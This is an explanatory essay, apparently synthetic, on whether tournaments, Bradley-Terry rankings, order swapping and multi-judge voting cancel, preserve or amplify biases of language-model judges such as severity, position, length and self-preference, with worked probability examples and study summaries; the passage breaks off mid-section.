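# Do tournaments and pairwise aggregation amplify or cancel the biases of individual judges?

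## Judges, biases and four ways of combining verdicts

A language-model judge is a large language model that evaluates text. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways of using one. The model either scores a single answer against some criteria (pointwise judging) or reads two answers together and picks the better one (pairwise judging). A verdict is one judgment by one judge on one candidate or pair. Verdicts from language models cost orders of magnitude less than those from human annotators, according to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), so developers can collect thousands of them and combine them.

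Pairwise verdicts are best known for producing rankings of AI models. On Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, a statistical model uses the votes to rank the chatbots, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses the leaderboard. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses language models instead of people for much of this kind of judging. In one of its tests, a set of simulated office projects, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compare pairs of submissions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

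Combined verdicts are also used to pick one answer out of many. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) studies best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n solutions to a problem and a judging procedure returns one of them. Search systems use judges to rank documents. Large machine-learning conferences now receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) compares ways of having a model screen them. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes using a model's comparisons only to find borderline papers, which would then get extra reviews. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) generates research hypotheses and ranks them in what its developers call an "idea tournament".

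Whether the combined result deserves more or less trust than a single verdict depends first on the kind of error the judges make.

### Noise and bias

Noise is error that varies at random when a judge is asked the same question repeatedly, while bias is error that leans the same way each time. Xu and colleagues attribute both to language-model judges.

Suppose answer A is short and correct, while answer B is longer and somewhat worse. One judge is unbiased but noisy, and picks A 73% of the time. If we ask it 25 times and take the majority verdict, A loses less than 1% of the time. Another judge is just as noisy but also favors long answers, so it picks A only 38% of the time. The majority of its 25 verdicts goes to B about 90% of the time. Repetition removed most of the noise from both judges but left the second judge's bias in place.

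This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent from one reading to the next, which is optimistic. A model may make the same mistake on a pair nearly every time. In a test by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, changed only 8% of its verdicts when asked again. A mistake peculiar to one pair may still average out over other opponents or other judges, but asking the same judge again does little to correct it.

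### Five kinds of bias

Ye and colleagues list twelve biases. Their usual test is to alter an answer, or the instructions, without changing which answer is correct, and check whether the verdict changes. For instance, they add an invented book citation to the worse of two answers, and an unbiased judge should still prefer the better one. A coarser grouping, by what each bias attaches to, is enough for thinking about aggregation.

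General severity shifts all of a judge's scores equally. For example, a harsh judge might take two points off every score, and a lenient one might add two. Huang and Zhou call the lenient case grade inflation and measure it as the average signed difference between a model's scores and human scores. Severity cancels out when one judge compares two candidates, because it shifts both equally. It can affect the result when a score has to reach a fixed threshold or when different judges score different candidates. With different judges, a weaker candidate with a lenient judge can outrank a stronger one with a strict judge, so Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) give each judge a separate severity term in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*.

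A judge with position bias favors whichever candidate comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of what the text says. *Who can we trust?* (2026) expresses this bias using two probabilities: that the judge prefers A when A comes first, and that it prefers B when B comes first. They sum to one if order doesn't affect the judge. If they are 0.7 and 0.6, the surplus of 0.3 reflects a bias toward the first position. Judges differ in both the direction and the strength of this bias.

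A judge has presentation bias when it rewards a feature of the text, such as length, formatting, a confident tone or an impressive citation, more than the feature is worth. A longer answer, for example, is often more complete, and a good judge should credit it for that. To isolate the bias, Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, builds pairs with equivalent content, so that the right verdict is a tie, and subtracts the share of verdicts for one version from the share for the other. If a judge picks the version with headings and bullet points 80 times in 100, picks the plain version 10 times and declares a tie 10 times, its style bias is 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1.

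*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs over those of other models. The term often also covers favoring models from the same company. Katoch and colleagues represent self-preference as an affinity between a particular judge and a particular candidate, so the same candidate can gain from one judge and not from another.

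Shared bias is a property of a group of judges, and any of the other four biases can be shared. A bias is shared when most judges on a panel have it in the same direction. Three judges that all favor bullet points share a presentation bias. Three judges from rival companies may each favor their own company's models, but they don't share that self-preference because they favor different candidates. If two of the three come from the same company, the majority does share it. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on its own. Huang and Zhou cite an analysis of 75,800 conference reviews in which AI reviewers agreed with one another excessively.

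### Four arrangements

Search systems usually retrieve, then rank. A first stage that needs little computation pulls a shortlist from a large collection, and a judge that needs more, the reranker, puts the shortlist in order. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) defines a reranker as a component that takes an initial list and outputs a permutation of it. A reranker therefore cannot recover documents that the first stage missed. *Re$^3$Rank* (2026) accordingly measures a reranker's recall over only the relevant documents in the shortlist. The reranker may score documents one at a time, compare them in pairs or order a whole list at once. According to *ResRank* (2026), the computation needed for a full pairwise ranking of n documents is proportional to n², or to n log n with a sorting method. For 100 documents, that means 4,950 comparisons to cover every pair, or under 700 with sorting.

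A knockout pairs the candidates off and drops the loser of each match until one remains. Its main advantage is that n candidates need only n − 1 matches, so eight answers take seven matches over three rounds. However, one bad verdict can eliminate a strong candidate early. In Guan and Du's version, several judges vote on each match, each attending to one aspect such as logical soundness. Every judge sees the pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts conflict, its vote goes to one of the two candidates at random.

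A third arrangement collects many pairwise verdicts and fits a statistical model to all of them. Nobody is eliminated. The simplest relative is a league, which ranks candidates by average win rate over many opponents; a round-robin is the league in which every pair meets. The usual statistical tool is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, which gives each candidate a strength q and derives the chance of winning from the difference in strengths:

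$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = s(q_A - q_B), \qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here s is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal strengths give s(0) = 0.5. If A is stronger by one unit, A wins with probability s(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, which is where the 73 readings out of 100 in the example above came from. Only differences in strength matter, so adding ten to every strength changes nothing. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. The fitted model can also compare candidates that never met. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model puts A two units above C and predicts that A would win 88% of their matches. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) ranks papers this way, using verdicts from many language-model reviewers on a small sample of the possible pairs.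 Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same kind of curve, but the classic version adjusts the two ratings after every match, so the result depends somewhat on the order of play.

Bias enters the formula as an addition to strength. Xu and colleagues write the judge's verdict as

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = s\big(q_A - q_B + c\,(x_A - x_B) + k\big)$$

with A shown first. The number x records a feature of each text, such as whether it is elaborate, c is the weight the judge gives that feature beyond its worth, and k is the advantage of the first slot. True quality plus the judge's bonus, q + cx, is the candidate's apparent quality. In the running example A is one unit better than B, but B is long and the judge's bonus for length is 1.5 units. B's apparent quality is then half a unit higher than A's, and with no position bias A wins with probability s(−0.5), about 0.38.

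Panel voting puts the same question to several judges and takes the majority verdict. The classic argument for it is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which assumes that judges err independently and that each is right more often than not. Artificial Analysis uses a three-judge majority in one of its tests, on questions where an answer must be complete and must not contradict the record. Its office-projects test also has a panel of three, but the judges don't vote. One judge, sampled from the panel, decides each comparison, which spreads the judges' biases over the whole set of matches.

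A single system can combine several of these arrangements. Guan and Du's procedure is a knockout in which a panel votes on every match. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026) starts with 151 retrieved papers, has a model choose five from each of eight groups, cuts those 40 to ten, and then scores the ten one at a time. Explaining what happened to a bias in such a system requires following it through each stage.

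### Cancel, preserve, amplify

The natural baseline is a single verdict from the same kind of judge. Aggregation cancels a bias if the final result is less biased than that verdict, preserves it if the result is equally biased, and amplifies it if the result is more biased. But "more biased" can mean at least three things, which lead to different conclusions in the example of the short answer and the long one.

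One measure of the bias is its size on the quality scale, and here aggregation leaves that size unchanged. The judge gives B a bonus of 1.5 units in a single verdict, and a Bradley-Terry fit to a thousand of its verdicts gives B the same bonus.

Another measure is the chance that the final choice is wrong. A single verdict favors the worse answer 62% of the time, and the majority of 25 does so 90% of the time. Some of this error is noise, since an unbiased judge also errs on 27% of single verdicts. The error due to bias is the gap between the two judges' error rates at the same number of verdicts. It grows from about 35 percentage points for one verdict to about 89 for the majority, so by this measure the same procedure amplified the bias. But if the judge's bonus for length were only half a unit, A would still appear better, and the chance of a wrong choice would fall from 38% for one verdict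 to about 10% for the majority of 25.

The last measure is the confidence reported with the result. After 400 verdicts from the biased judge, a standard 95% interval for A's win rate runs from about 33% to 43%. The whole interval lies below 50%, so B's superiority would appear settled. Katoch and colleagues warn of this effect on confidence, noting that more comparisons narrow the interval around a biased estimate without correcting the bias.

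Some of the disagreement in this literature, as in work on judge quality generally, comes from writers using different measures. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that the usual consistency checks, such as how often a verdict flips when the order changes, are a poor guide to whether the final ranking is accurate, because most flips occur between candidates of nearly equal strength. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, argues that a judge's scores can correlate respectably with reference labels overall even if the judge chooses badly among the answers to one prompt. Huang and Zhou distinguish a method's ranking of papers from the accept-or-reject decisions that follow, since a lenient judge may rank papers sensibly and reject almost none of them.

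There are three competing views. The first is that judges' errors point in different directions, so they cancel with enough verdicts, orders and judges. The second is that a bias common to the verdicts carries over in full to the combined result, and more data only makes that result look more certain. The third is that combining verdicts can enlarge a bias, through side-by-side comparison, repeated rounds of elimination or interaction among the judges. Soumik cites 2025 work by Ma and colleagues in which additional perspectives amplified certain biases.

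## The case that aggregation cancels bias

Aggregation may cancel bias through three mechanisms. Comparing two candidates removes any bias that a judge applies equally to both. Showing each pair in both orders gives each candidate the favored position once. Voting lets judges who lean one way offset judges who lean the other. Each mechanism works on a different kind of bias, so evidence that one works doesn't show that the others do.

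### Subtracting severity

The subtraction argument is older than language models. British exam boards set their own papers, and researchers check whether a given grade requires the same performance at every board. They used to ask examiners whether a script (one student's written answers) was above, at or below a grade boundary, and the answer depended partly on how strict the examiner was. In the late 1990s they began asking which of two scripts was better. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, says one advantage of this method is that how strict each examiner is no longer matters.

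The algebra takes one line. Suppose a judge's impression of a candidate is the candidate's true quality q plus a constant h, which is negative for a harsh judge and positive for a lenient one. The difference between two impressions is

$$(q_A + h) - (q_B + h) = q_A - q_B$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so A's chance of winning is s(q_A − q_B) for any h. Bramley credits the psychometrician David Andrich with showing this in 1978.

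Judges with different standards can therefore contribute to one ranking. Suppose a harsh judge compares A with C many times, and a lenient judge compares B with C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of a win (the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses) equal the difference between the two items' strengths (q), so the harsh judge's verdicts give q_A − q_C and the lenient judge's give q_B − q_C. Subtracting the second from the first gives q_A − q_B, although neither judge compared A with B.

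Separate scores offer no such protection when different judges score different candidates. An evaluator can cause this by accident while trying to remove another bias. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, describes the effect of dropping every score that a judge gives to a model from its own family. This suppresses self-preference, but the models' averages then come from different sets of judges. A model gains if the judge from its own family is strict, because that judge's scores no longer lower its average. In the English-language results, this lifted an Opus model from second place to first.

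Subtraction removes a judge's severity exactly, but it leaves other biases in place. A bonus for length goes to only one candidate, so the long answer from the earlier example keeps its advantage of 1.5 units. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, make the same argument about exam marking, on the condition that the judges perceive differences in quality using shared criteria. An examiner who cares more about handwriting than the others do doesn't meet this condition, because they differ in criteria and not just in severity.

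Aggregation is also arguably not what removes severity here, because a single pairwise verdict is already unaffected by how severe the judge is. The advantage over pointwise scoring comes from the comparison itself, but comparisons don't show whether all the candidates are good or all are bad. Bramley describes a version of this as the most serious practical problem in the exam studies, where researchers could find differences between boards but couldn't convert them into marks.

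Pairwise judging may also reduce errors other than differences in severity. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had two judge models evaluate six candidate answers to each of 300 situations. The judges agreed on about 75% of pairs when the preferred answer was the one each had scored higher separately, and on about 88% when they compared the two answers directly in both orders. Severity can't explain the improvement, because comparing two separate scores from the same judge already cancels it. The comparisons must have reduced some other error, perhaps a standard that drifted from one reading to the next. The improvement wasn't universal, since separate scores for overall quality were already more reliable than separate scores for the attributes in this test. Closer agreement also doesn't rule out a mistake that both judges share.

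### Balancing the order

Position bias does survive in a single comparison, so here the design of the whole set of comparisons matters. Write d for the true difference q_A − q_B, and k, as before, for the advantage of the first slot. The log odds that A wins are then

$$\text{A first: } d + k \qquad\qquad \text{A second: } d - k$$

The average of the two is d, so the position effect cancels. Half their difference is k, so the same data also show how biased the judge is.

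Suppose two answers have d = 1, so that an unbiased judge picks A 73% of the time. A judge with a strong first-slot bias of k = 1.5 picks A 92% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. An evaluator who always put B first would conclude that B was better. The log odds of the two rates are 2.5 and −0.5, which average to 1, the correct value of d.

Averaging the win rates is simpler but gives a slightly different result. The average of 92% and 38% is 65%, which corresponds to a difference of 0.62 units instead of 1. If k is constant, this average always favors the better candidate, but it shrinks the gap by different proportions for different pairs. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that order-averaged probabilities generally don't fit any single set of Bradley-Terry strengths, and recommends estimating a separate k for each judge as part of the fit. As long as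 the comparisons link all the candidates, showing even one pair in both orders is enough in principle to separate k from quality.

Cai and colleagues also tested badly unbalanced orders. Using five order-sensitive judges, they swapped only 5% of the comparisons and left the rest in a fixed order. A ranking fit that ignored order and judge identity became markedly worse at predicting human preferences on three datasets. The fits with a position term stayed stable, even after they added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. Balancing the orders and including a position term in the model can therefore partly substitute for each other.

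Both methods assume that the first slot is worth the same to A as to B. Suppose A is better by 1 unit of log odds but gains only 0.5 from coming first, while B gains 3, perhaps because B's confident opening affects how the judge reads A. The log odds of a win for A are then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 when A comes first and 1 − 3 = −2 when B does. Their average is −0.25, so B appears better even though the design is balanced. In general, half the difference between the two advantages remains in the result. Swapping the order cannot reveal the problem, because the same two win rates would arise if B really were slightly better and the position effect were constant.

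The damage is milder if the advantage varies from pair to pair but is equal for the two candidates within each pair. Averaging the log odds still works for each pair separately, but a model with one k per judge will fit some pairs badly, and averaged win rates will shrink some gaps more than others.

Turning conflicting verdicts into ties causes a different loss, because an evaluator can no longer tell whether a tie comes from a strongly biased judge or from two equally good answers. *EigenBench* (2025), which has models judge one another's values, collects verdicts in both orders and records a tie when the judge's preference changes with the order. With d = 1, k = 1.5 and independent errors in the two readings, A wins both readings 35% of the time, B wins both 5% of the time, and the remaining 60% become ties. With k = 4, about 95% would be ties. Counting a tie as half a win still leaves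 A ahead on average.

How much a tie harms the ranking depends on how close the two candidates are in strength. Brocai and Becker point out that when candidates are nearly equal, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a judge will sometimes reverse its own verdict, and these reversals average out. A reversal between candidates of very different strength is strong evidence of error. Such errors compress the estimated scale and worsen the ranking for the same number of comparisons.

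In *PSYCHEPASS*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) went further than swapping. They had 12 models act as counselors in sessions of 40 to 50 turns with each of 100 simulated clients, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, compared pairs of sessions. In a pilot that only swapped the order, the session in the first position won 56.8% of the time and the session in the second won 37.5%, so they considered swapping insufficient. They then cut the dialogues into stages and interleaved them, with A before B in stage one, B before A in stage two, and so on. The split became 47.4% to 46.0%.

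The change is large, but the pilot doesn't establish that swapping left the *ranking* biased. When every match runs in both orders, each model occupies the first position equally often. A biased judge will still award more wins to one position, but the algebra above shows that this can cancel between models. Interleaving clearly removed most of the position bias from the individual verdicts, which should mean fewer contradictions and less shrinkage. After interleaving, Chen and colleagues found that verdicts changed with order mainly between models of similar ability. The method also suited the material, because a script led every client through the same five phases. A short answer or a mathematical proof may not divide into matching stages.

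### Voting across judges

Severity and position bias can be corrected with a single judge. Voting is supposed to correct the remaining biases by adding judges who don't have them.

The theoretical support is Condorcet's jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it for a choice between two options, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and the voters' chances of being right are statistically independent, then the majority of an odd-sized panel is more likely to be right the larger the panel is, and this probability approaches certainty.

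This is because two judges added to a panel with an odd number of members can change the result only if the panel was split by a single vote and both of them side with the minority. If each judge is right with probability p, the ratio of wrong decisions corrected to right decisions overturned is p to 1 − p. When each judge is right 70% of the time, the two new judges correct seven wrong decisions for every three right ones they overturn, so the larger panel is better. At 40%, the new judges correct four wrong decisions for every six right ones they overturn, so the larger panel is worse.

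With nine judges, the probability that at least five are right is

$$\sum_{i=5}^{9} \binom{9}{i} p^i (1-p)^{9-i}$$

This comes to 90% when p is 0.7. Now suppose some items contain a polished but wrong answer, and a bias toward polish leaves each judge right only 40% of the time on those items. The same formula gives 27% for these items. The table shows both cases for panels of several sizes, along with the overall result if one item in five is misleading.

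| Independent judges | Majority right, ordinary items | Majority right, misleading items | Majority right, all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 70% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% | 77% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 82% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Voting removed noise from the ordinary items but made the judges' shared error more consistent on the misleading ones. An evaluator who looked only at the last column, where nine judges beat one by 13 percentage points, might wrongly conclude that voting had reduced the bias. Overall accuracy falls slightly in very large panels, because accuracy on ordinary items stops improving before accuracy on misleading items stops falling.

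The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general tension between the theorem's two conditions, independence and competence. Voters who never communicate can still make the same errors because they rely on the same evidence or were trained in the same methods. Looking separately at each situation in which those influences are fixed, such as trials where a convincing witness is lying, can restore independence. But in some of those situations most voters will be wrong, and the competence condition fails. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found strongly correlated errors among language-model judges, which makes the independence condition doubtful for them.

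Voting is more promising against biases that point in different directions, and self-preference is the clearest case. Suppose judges from companies X, Y and Z each give their own company's model a bonus of 1.5 units. If X's model meets an equally good model from Z, judge X picks X's model 82% of the time, judge Z picks Z's model 82% of the time, and judge Y is neutral. The biases cancel, and the majority picks each model half the time.

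If X's model is instead compared with an equally good model from a company with no judge on the panel, no other judge offsets judge X's bias. The majority then picks X's model 66% of the time, compared with 82% for judge X alone, so the panel reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If two of the three judges come from company X, the majority picks X's model 82% of the time, the same as one of those judges alone.

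### Evidence from panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) is the standard reference for panels. It combined three small models from different companies, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and compared the panel with GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge. These models are long out of date, but the design is still influential.

On three sets of factual questions, each judge decided whether an answer matched a reference, and the majority vote was the panel's verdict. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with human annotators, corrected for chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The panel scored 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, against 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The panel's ranking of chatbots was also closer than GPT-4's to the ranking from human votes. Running all three small models cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as running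 GPT-4.

These results are stronger evidence against using GPT-4 alone than for voting. The panel beat its best member by at most 0.014 on these question sets, and on one of them Haiku alone did slightly better. GPT-4's weak performance was also partly due to its instructions, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on the first set from 0.63 to 0.73. The panel's practical advantage was that nobody had to know in advance which small model would be best on which questions.

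Verga and colleagues measured bias more directly. They took each judge's estimate of each model's accuracy and subtracted the estimate from human annotators. On one dataset, these differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the most uneven judge. A judge that was equally harsh to every model would have a standard deviation of zero, so this measures favoritism between models, which distorts rankings. On another dataset, each judge overrated its own answers by more than the other judges did. In the chatbot ranking, GPT-4 put another version of GPT-4 second, while human votes put it fourth. Self-preference leads different judges to favor different models, so a panel drawn from three companies should dilute it, and the panel's smaller standard deviation is consistent with that.

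*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) provides a more current test with ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models rated just over 500 sentences for sentiment and a similar number for toxicity, each on four rating scales and with three levels of detail in the instructions, for a total of 120 judge designs per task. Bias here means the average signed difference between a judge's ratings and human ratings, after conversion to a seven-point scale, so it measures general severity or leniency.

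Vaugrante and Hagendorff then formed every possible group of three designs under several rules and compared the average size of the groups' bias with that of a single judge. Groups of three different models, with scale and instructions free to vary, had 37.0% less bias for sentiment and 34.6% less for toxicity. When the three models had to share a scale and a level of detail, the reductions were 27.9% and 18.6%. Varying only the scale seemed to reduce bias for toxicity by 25.2%, but the reduction fell to 4.6% once they excluded one problematic scale, which ran from −3 to 3. Most of the benefit came from using different models. Adding a second judge helped most, and judges beyond the third added little.

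If each judge's bias were drawn independently from a bell curve centered on zero, averaging three judges would reduce the typical bias by 1 − 1/√3, or about 42%. If all judges had the same bias, averaging would not reduce it. A reduction of 37% is close to the independent case, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff find that each model has its own tendency to rate high or low across both tasks. The 18.6% reduction for toxicity with shared settings is much further from it. A likely reason is the −3 to 3 scale, which led judges to overrate toxicity by 0.31 points on average. When all three members of a group use that scale, their errors tend to be in the same direction.

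A single judge's average bias was small, at 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, so reducing it by a third removes only a few hundredths of a point. Since this bias is severity, a pairwise comparison would have removed the part that is constant across sentences even with a single judge.

In the same study's second task, which is closer to panel voting, the ten models checked 600 answers to very difficult questions against the correct answers. On 124 items where at least 90% of the judge designs agreed, all 27 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were to accept a wrong answer, and all 57 of GPT-5.6 Terra's were to reject a right one. A panel containing both would have combined errors in opposite directions. On the 47 most ambiguous items, however, accepting a wrong answer was the more common error for all ten models, making up 60% to 97% of each model's errors. Part of that may reflect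 how many of the ambiguous answers were wrong, since a judge can make this error only when the answer is wrong. Still, it suggests that judges with opposite leanings on fairly clear items may err in the same direction on the hard ones, where a panel's help would matter most.

The case for cancellation is therefore strong for severity, for a position effect that is equal for both candidates, and for self-preference on a panel whose members have different favorites. Each of these biases either differs in direction between judges or depends on something the evaluator can rearrange, such as the order of two texts. If most judges prefer longer answers, that bias meets neither condition. Swapping the order does not change which answer is longer, and another judge with the same preference adds another vote for it, so the panel cannot cancel the bias without a statistical correction for length.

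## The case that aggregation preserves bias and makes it look certain

On the second view, this point about length applies to every bias that recurs across verdicts, and the Bradley-Terry model shows why.

### What a ranking converges on

Suppose an evaluator has bought so many verdicts that the observed win rate for every pair is almost exact. If the judge adds a bonus c for some feature x, the log odds that it picks A over B are

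$$(q_A + c\,x_A) - (q_B + c\,x_B)$$

A fit that ignores the feature has only one number per candidate, the fitted strength r, and it puts the log odds at r_A − r_B. Each win rate corresponds to exactly one value of the log odds, so the fit can match all the win rates only if the two expressions are equal for every pair. That requires

$$r = q + c\,x + \text{constant}$$

The ranking therefore converges on apparent quality. Xu and colleagues prove this for the Thurstone model, which uses a bell curve where Bradley-Terry uses the logistic function, and the same argument covers both. They assume that the evaluator randomizes the order, so that position bias averages out. The formula for r does not include the number of comparisons, so adding more only brings the fit closer to q + cx.

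If x is 1 for elaborate answers and 0 for terse ones, the terse answers are in the right order among themselves, and so are the elaborate ones, but every elaborate answer scores c units too high relative to the terse ones. Comparing each answer with more opponents doesn't remove this error, because an elaborate answer gets the same bonus in every match against a terse one.

### From 60% to 97%

Suppose a judge compares a terse answer of quality 1.0 with an elaborate answer of quality 0.4, and adds 1.0 for elaboration. The elaborate answer's apparent quality is 1.4, so it leads by 0.4 and wins a single verdict with probability s(0.4), or about 60%. If the evaluator collects 100 independent verdicts, the elaborate answer wins a majority about 97% of the time. Without the bonus, it would win 35% of single verdicts and less than 1% of majorities.

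The bonus is still 1.0, but aggregation is now nearly certain to produce the wrong order, and the evaluator is nearly certain that order is right. After ten verdicts that split six to four, a standard 95% interval for the elaborate answer's lead runs from about −0.9 to 1.7, which includes the true lead of −0.6. After 100 verdicts that split sixty to forty, the interval runs from just above 0 to 0.8 and no longer includes the true lead. After 10,000 verdicts in the same proportion, it runs from about 0.36 to 0.44. The interval accurately estimates the judge's preference, but it becomes a worse estimate of quality as verdicts are added.

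Nothing in the verdicts gives the error away, since the same win rates would arise if the elaborate answer really were better by 0.4.

An evaluator who checks average accuracy may not notice either. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested judges that decide whether a long report or coding session meets a stated requirement. Majority voting made the verdicts more reliable overall, with diminishing returns. Such an overall gain can hide the harm that voting does on misleading items.

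### A plateau in practice

Real judges might not behave like the formula, so Xu and colleagues built a test in which they knew every candidate's true quality. The candidates were short overviews of the Moon, each made of six statements drawn from a bank of true and false ones. Quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. In about half of the overviews, chosen independently of quality, each statement also had an authoritative-sounding clause that added no content. Every pool had thirty overviews, exactly five of them fully correct, and the task was to find those five.

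With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as the judge, an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking found half of the top five on average after 120 comparisons, and still only half after all 870, which covered every pair in both orders. Noise would have shrunk over that range. Concentrating the comparisons on candidates near the cut-off raised the share found after 120 comparisons from 50% to 51%. Four other inexpensive judges found between 56% and 80% of the top five with all the comparisons. Showing each pair in both orders and taking the majority, the usual remedy for position bias, made no difference on average across these five judges.

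These judges apparently rewarded the appearance of substance. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, it chose the elaborated version every time, but it penalized answers padded with obvious filler.

Seven stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found all five correct overviews without correction. That is encouraging, but each judged only one to three pools, and a capable model may already know which statements about the Moon are false. The extra clauses might sway a judge more on subjects where it can't check the content as easily. The plateau is good evidence about cheap judges, the ones people can afford to run thousands of times.

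Katoch and colleagues looked for similar effects in MT-Bench, an older chatbot benchmark, using verdicts from GPT-4. They estimated that GPT-4 gave models from its own family a bonus of 0.41 units, enough to win about 60% of comparisons with an equally good rival. The estimated bonus for length was smaller, at 0.16 units per standard deviation. GPT-4 also tended to favor the answer in the second slot. This bias would have canceled under a balanced schedule, but one model, Claude-v1, appeared second far more often than first, so the bias became part of its score.

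Correcting for all of this changed the order of about 10% of the model pairs, even with all the data. This shows that the choice of analysis matters, but not that the corrected ranking is the true one. Puzzlingly, Katoch and colleagues report that the largest upward corrections went to models affiliated with the judge's provider, although removing a bonus should have moved them down. Their simulation of 30 models provides clearer evidence because they knew the true order. When the schedule was unbalanced, simple win rates and average scores stopped improving well short of recovering that order, even at the largest sample sizes.

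*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) ranked six chatbots using judge models and checked the results against human preferences from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). The judges' uncorrected verdicts distorted the win rates and could also change the order of the chatbots.

### Decisive judges and smooth rankings

Some judges produce confident rankings even before anyone adds more data. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) had 48 judges score the answers of 63 AI systems to 500 prompts. The judges came from ten language models, each prompted in four ways, and eight reward models, which are trained to output a quality score, all now old. When human voters preferred the stronger of two systems about 80% of the time, the largest Llama 3.1 model tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues call such judges decisive.

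In log odds, 80% is 1.39 units and 90% is 2.20, so this judge stretched the gap by a factor of about 1.6. Stretching every gap by the same factor leaves the order unchanged and lets an evaluator separate two systems with fewer verdicts. Decisive judges did produce rankings closer to the human one, with a correlation of 0.55 across judges. But the judge stretches gaps in apparent quality, which include whatever the bias has added. In the example of the terse and elaborate answers, the worse answer's lead would grow from 0.4 to about 0.63, and it would win 65% of single verdicts instead of 60%.

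The cause is uncertain. Human votes come from many people with different tastes, which pulls the resulting win rates toward 50%, so the judges may look extreme only by comparison. Gera and colleagues also suggest that the judges may use shortcuts to recognize answers from strong systems. The language models were generally most decisive when asked to rate an answer's quality in words, from very bad to very good, so a judge can exaggerate the gap between two answers without seeing them side by side.

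Gera and colleagues measured favoritism after adjusting for decisiveness, which is how sharply a judge separates the systems. Most judges strongly overrated a model called Athene-70B and often ranked it first. They underrated one version of GPT-4, which humans ranked 27th but which had a median rank of 38 among the judges. Averaging over 500 prompts did not remove these errors, which recurred across judges. The human votes came from a different but similar set of prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Judges with more uneven favoritism produced worse rankings, and favoritism was almost unrelated to decisiveness.

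Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* that the ranking step hides how unreliable the verdicts are. They studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions in which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline answer. They had the judges score each pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. If a judge follows its instructions, the five scores should largely determine the verdict. The scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned on, and about 90% with it turned off. When the verdicts were converted into Elo-style ratings, as is usual for the benchmark, the unexplained share fell to almost zero.

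Feuer and colleagues conclude that the conversion conceals real uncertainty. However, averaging is supposed to remove noise, so a drop this large could be entirely legitimate. If only 10% of the variation in single verdicts reflects real differences between models and the rest is independent noise, averaging over 500 questions raises the real share to about 98%, because it divides the variance of the noise by 500. But a stable preference for something outside the five criteria could produce an equally smooth ranking, so an evaluator shouldn't cite the smoothness as evidence that the judge is reliable. The test also measures only whether verdicts follow from the judge's own ratings, not whether they are right.

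They also object that Bradley-Terry forces the candidates onto a single scale. A judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of strengths can represent that cycle. Such cycles may be rare. Brocai and Becker found essentially none with six small judges on two collections of school texts, once they treated verdicts that changed with the order of presentation as ties. Most of the inconsistencies they found were milder. A judge could not separate A from B or B from C but did separate A from C, as one would expect from a judge with limited precision.

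### When the ranking is right anyway

A biased judge can still produce the right order. If A is better than B, the ranking reverses them only when

$$0 < q_A - q_B < c\,(x_B - x_A)$$

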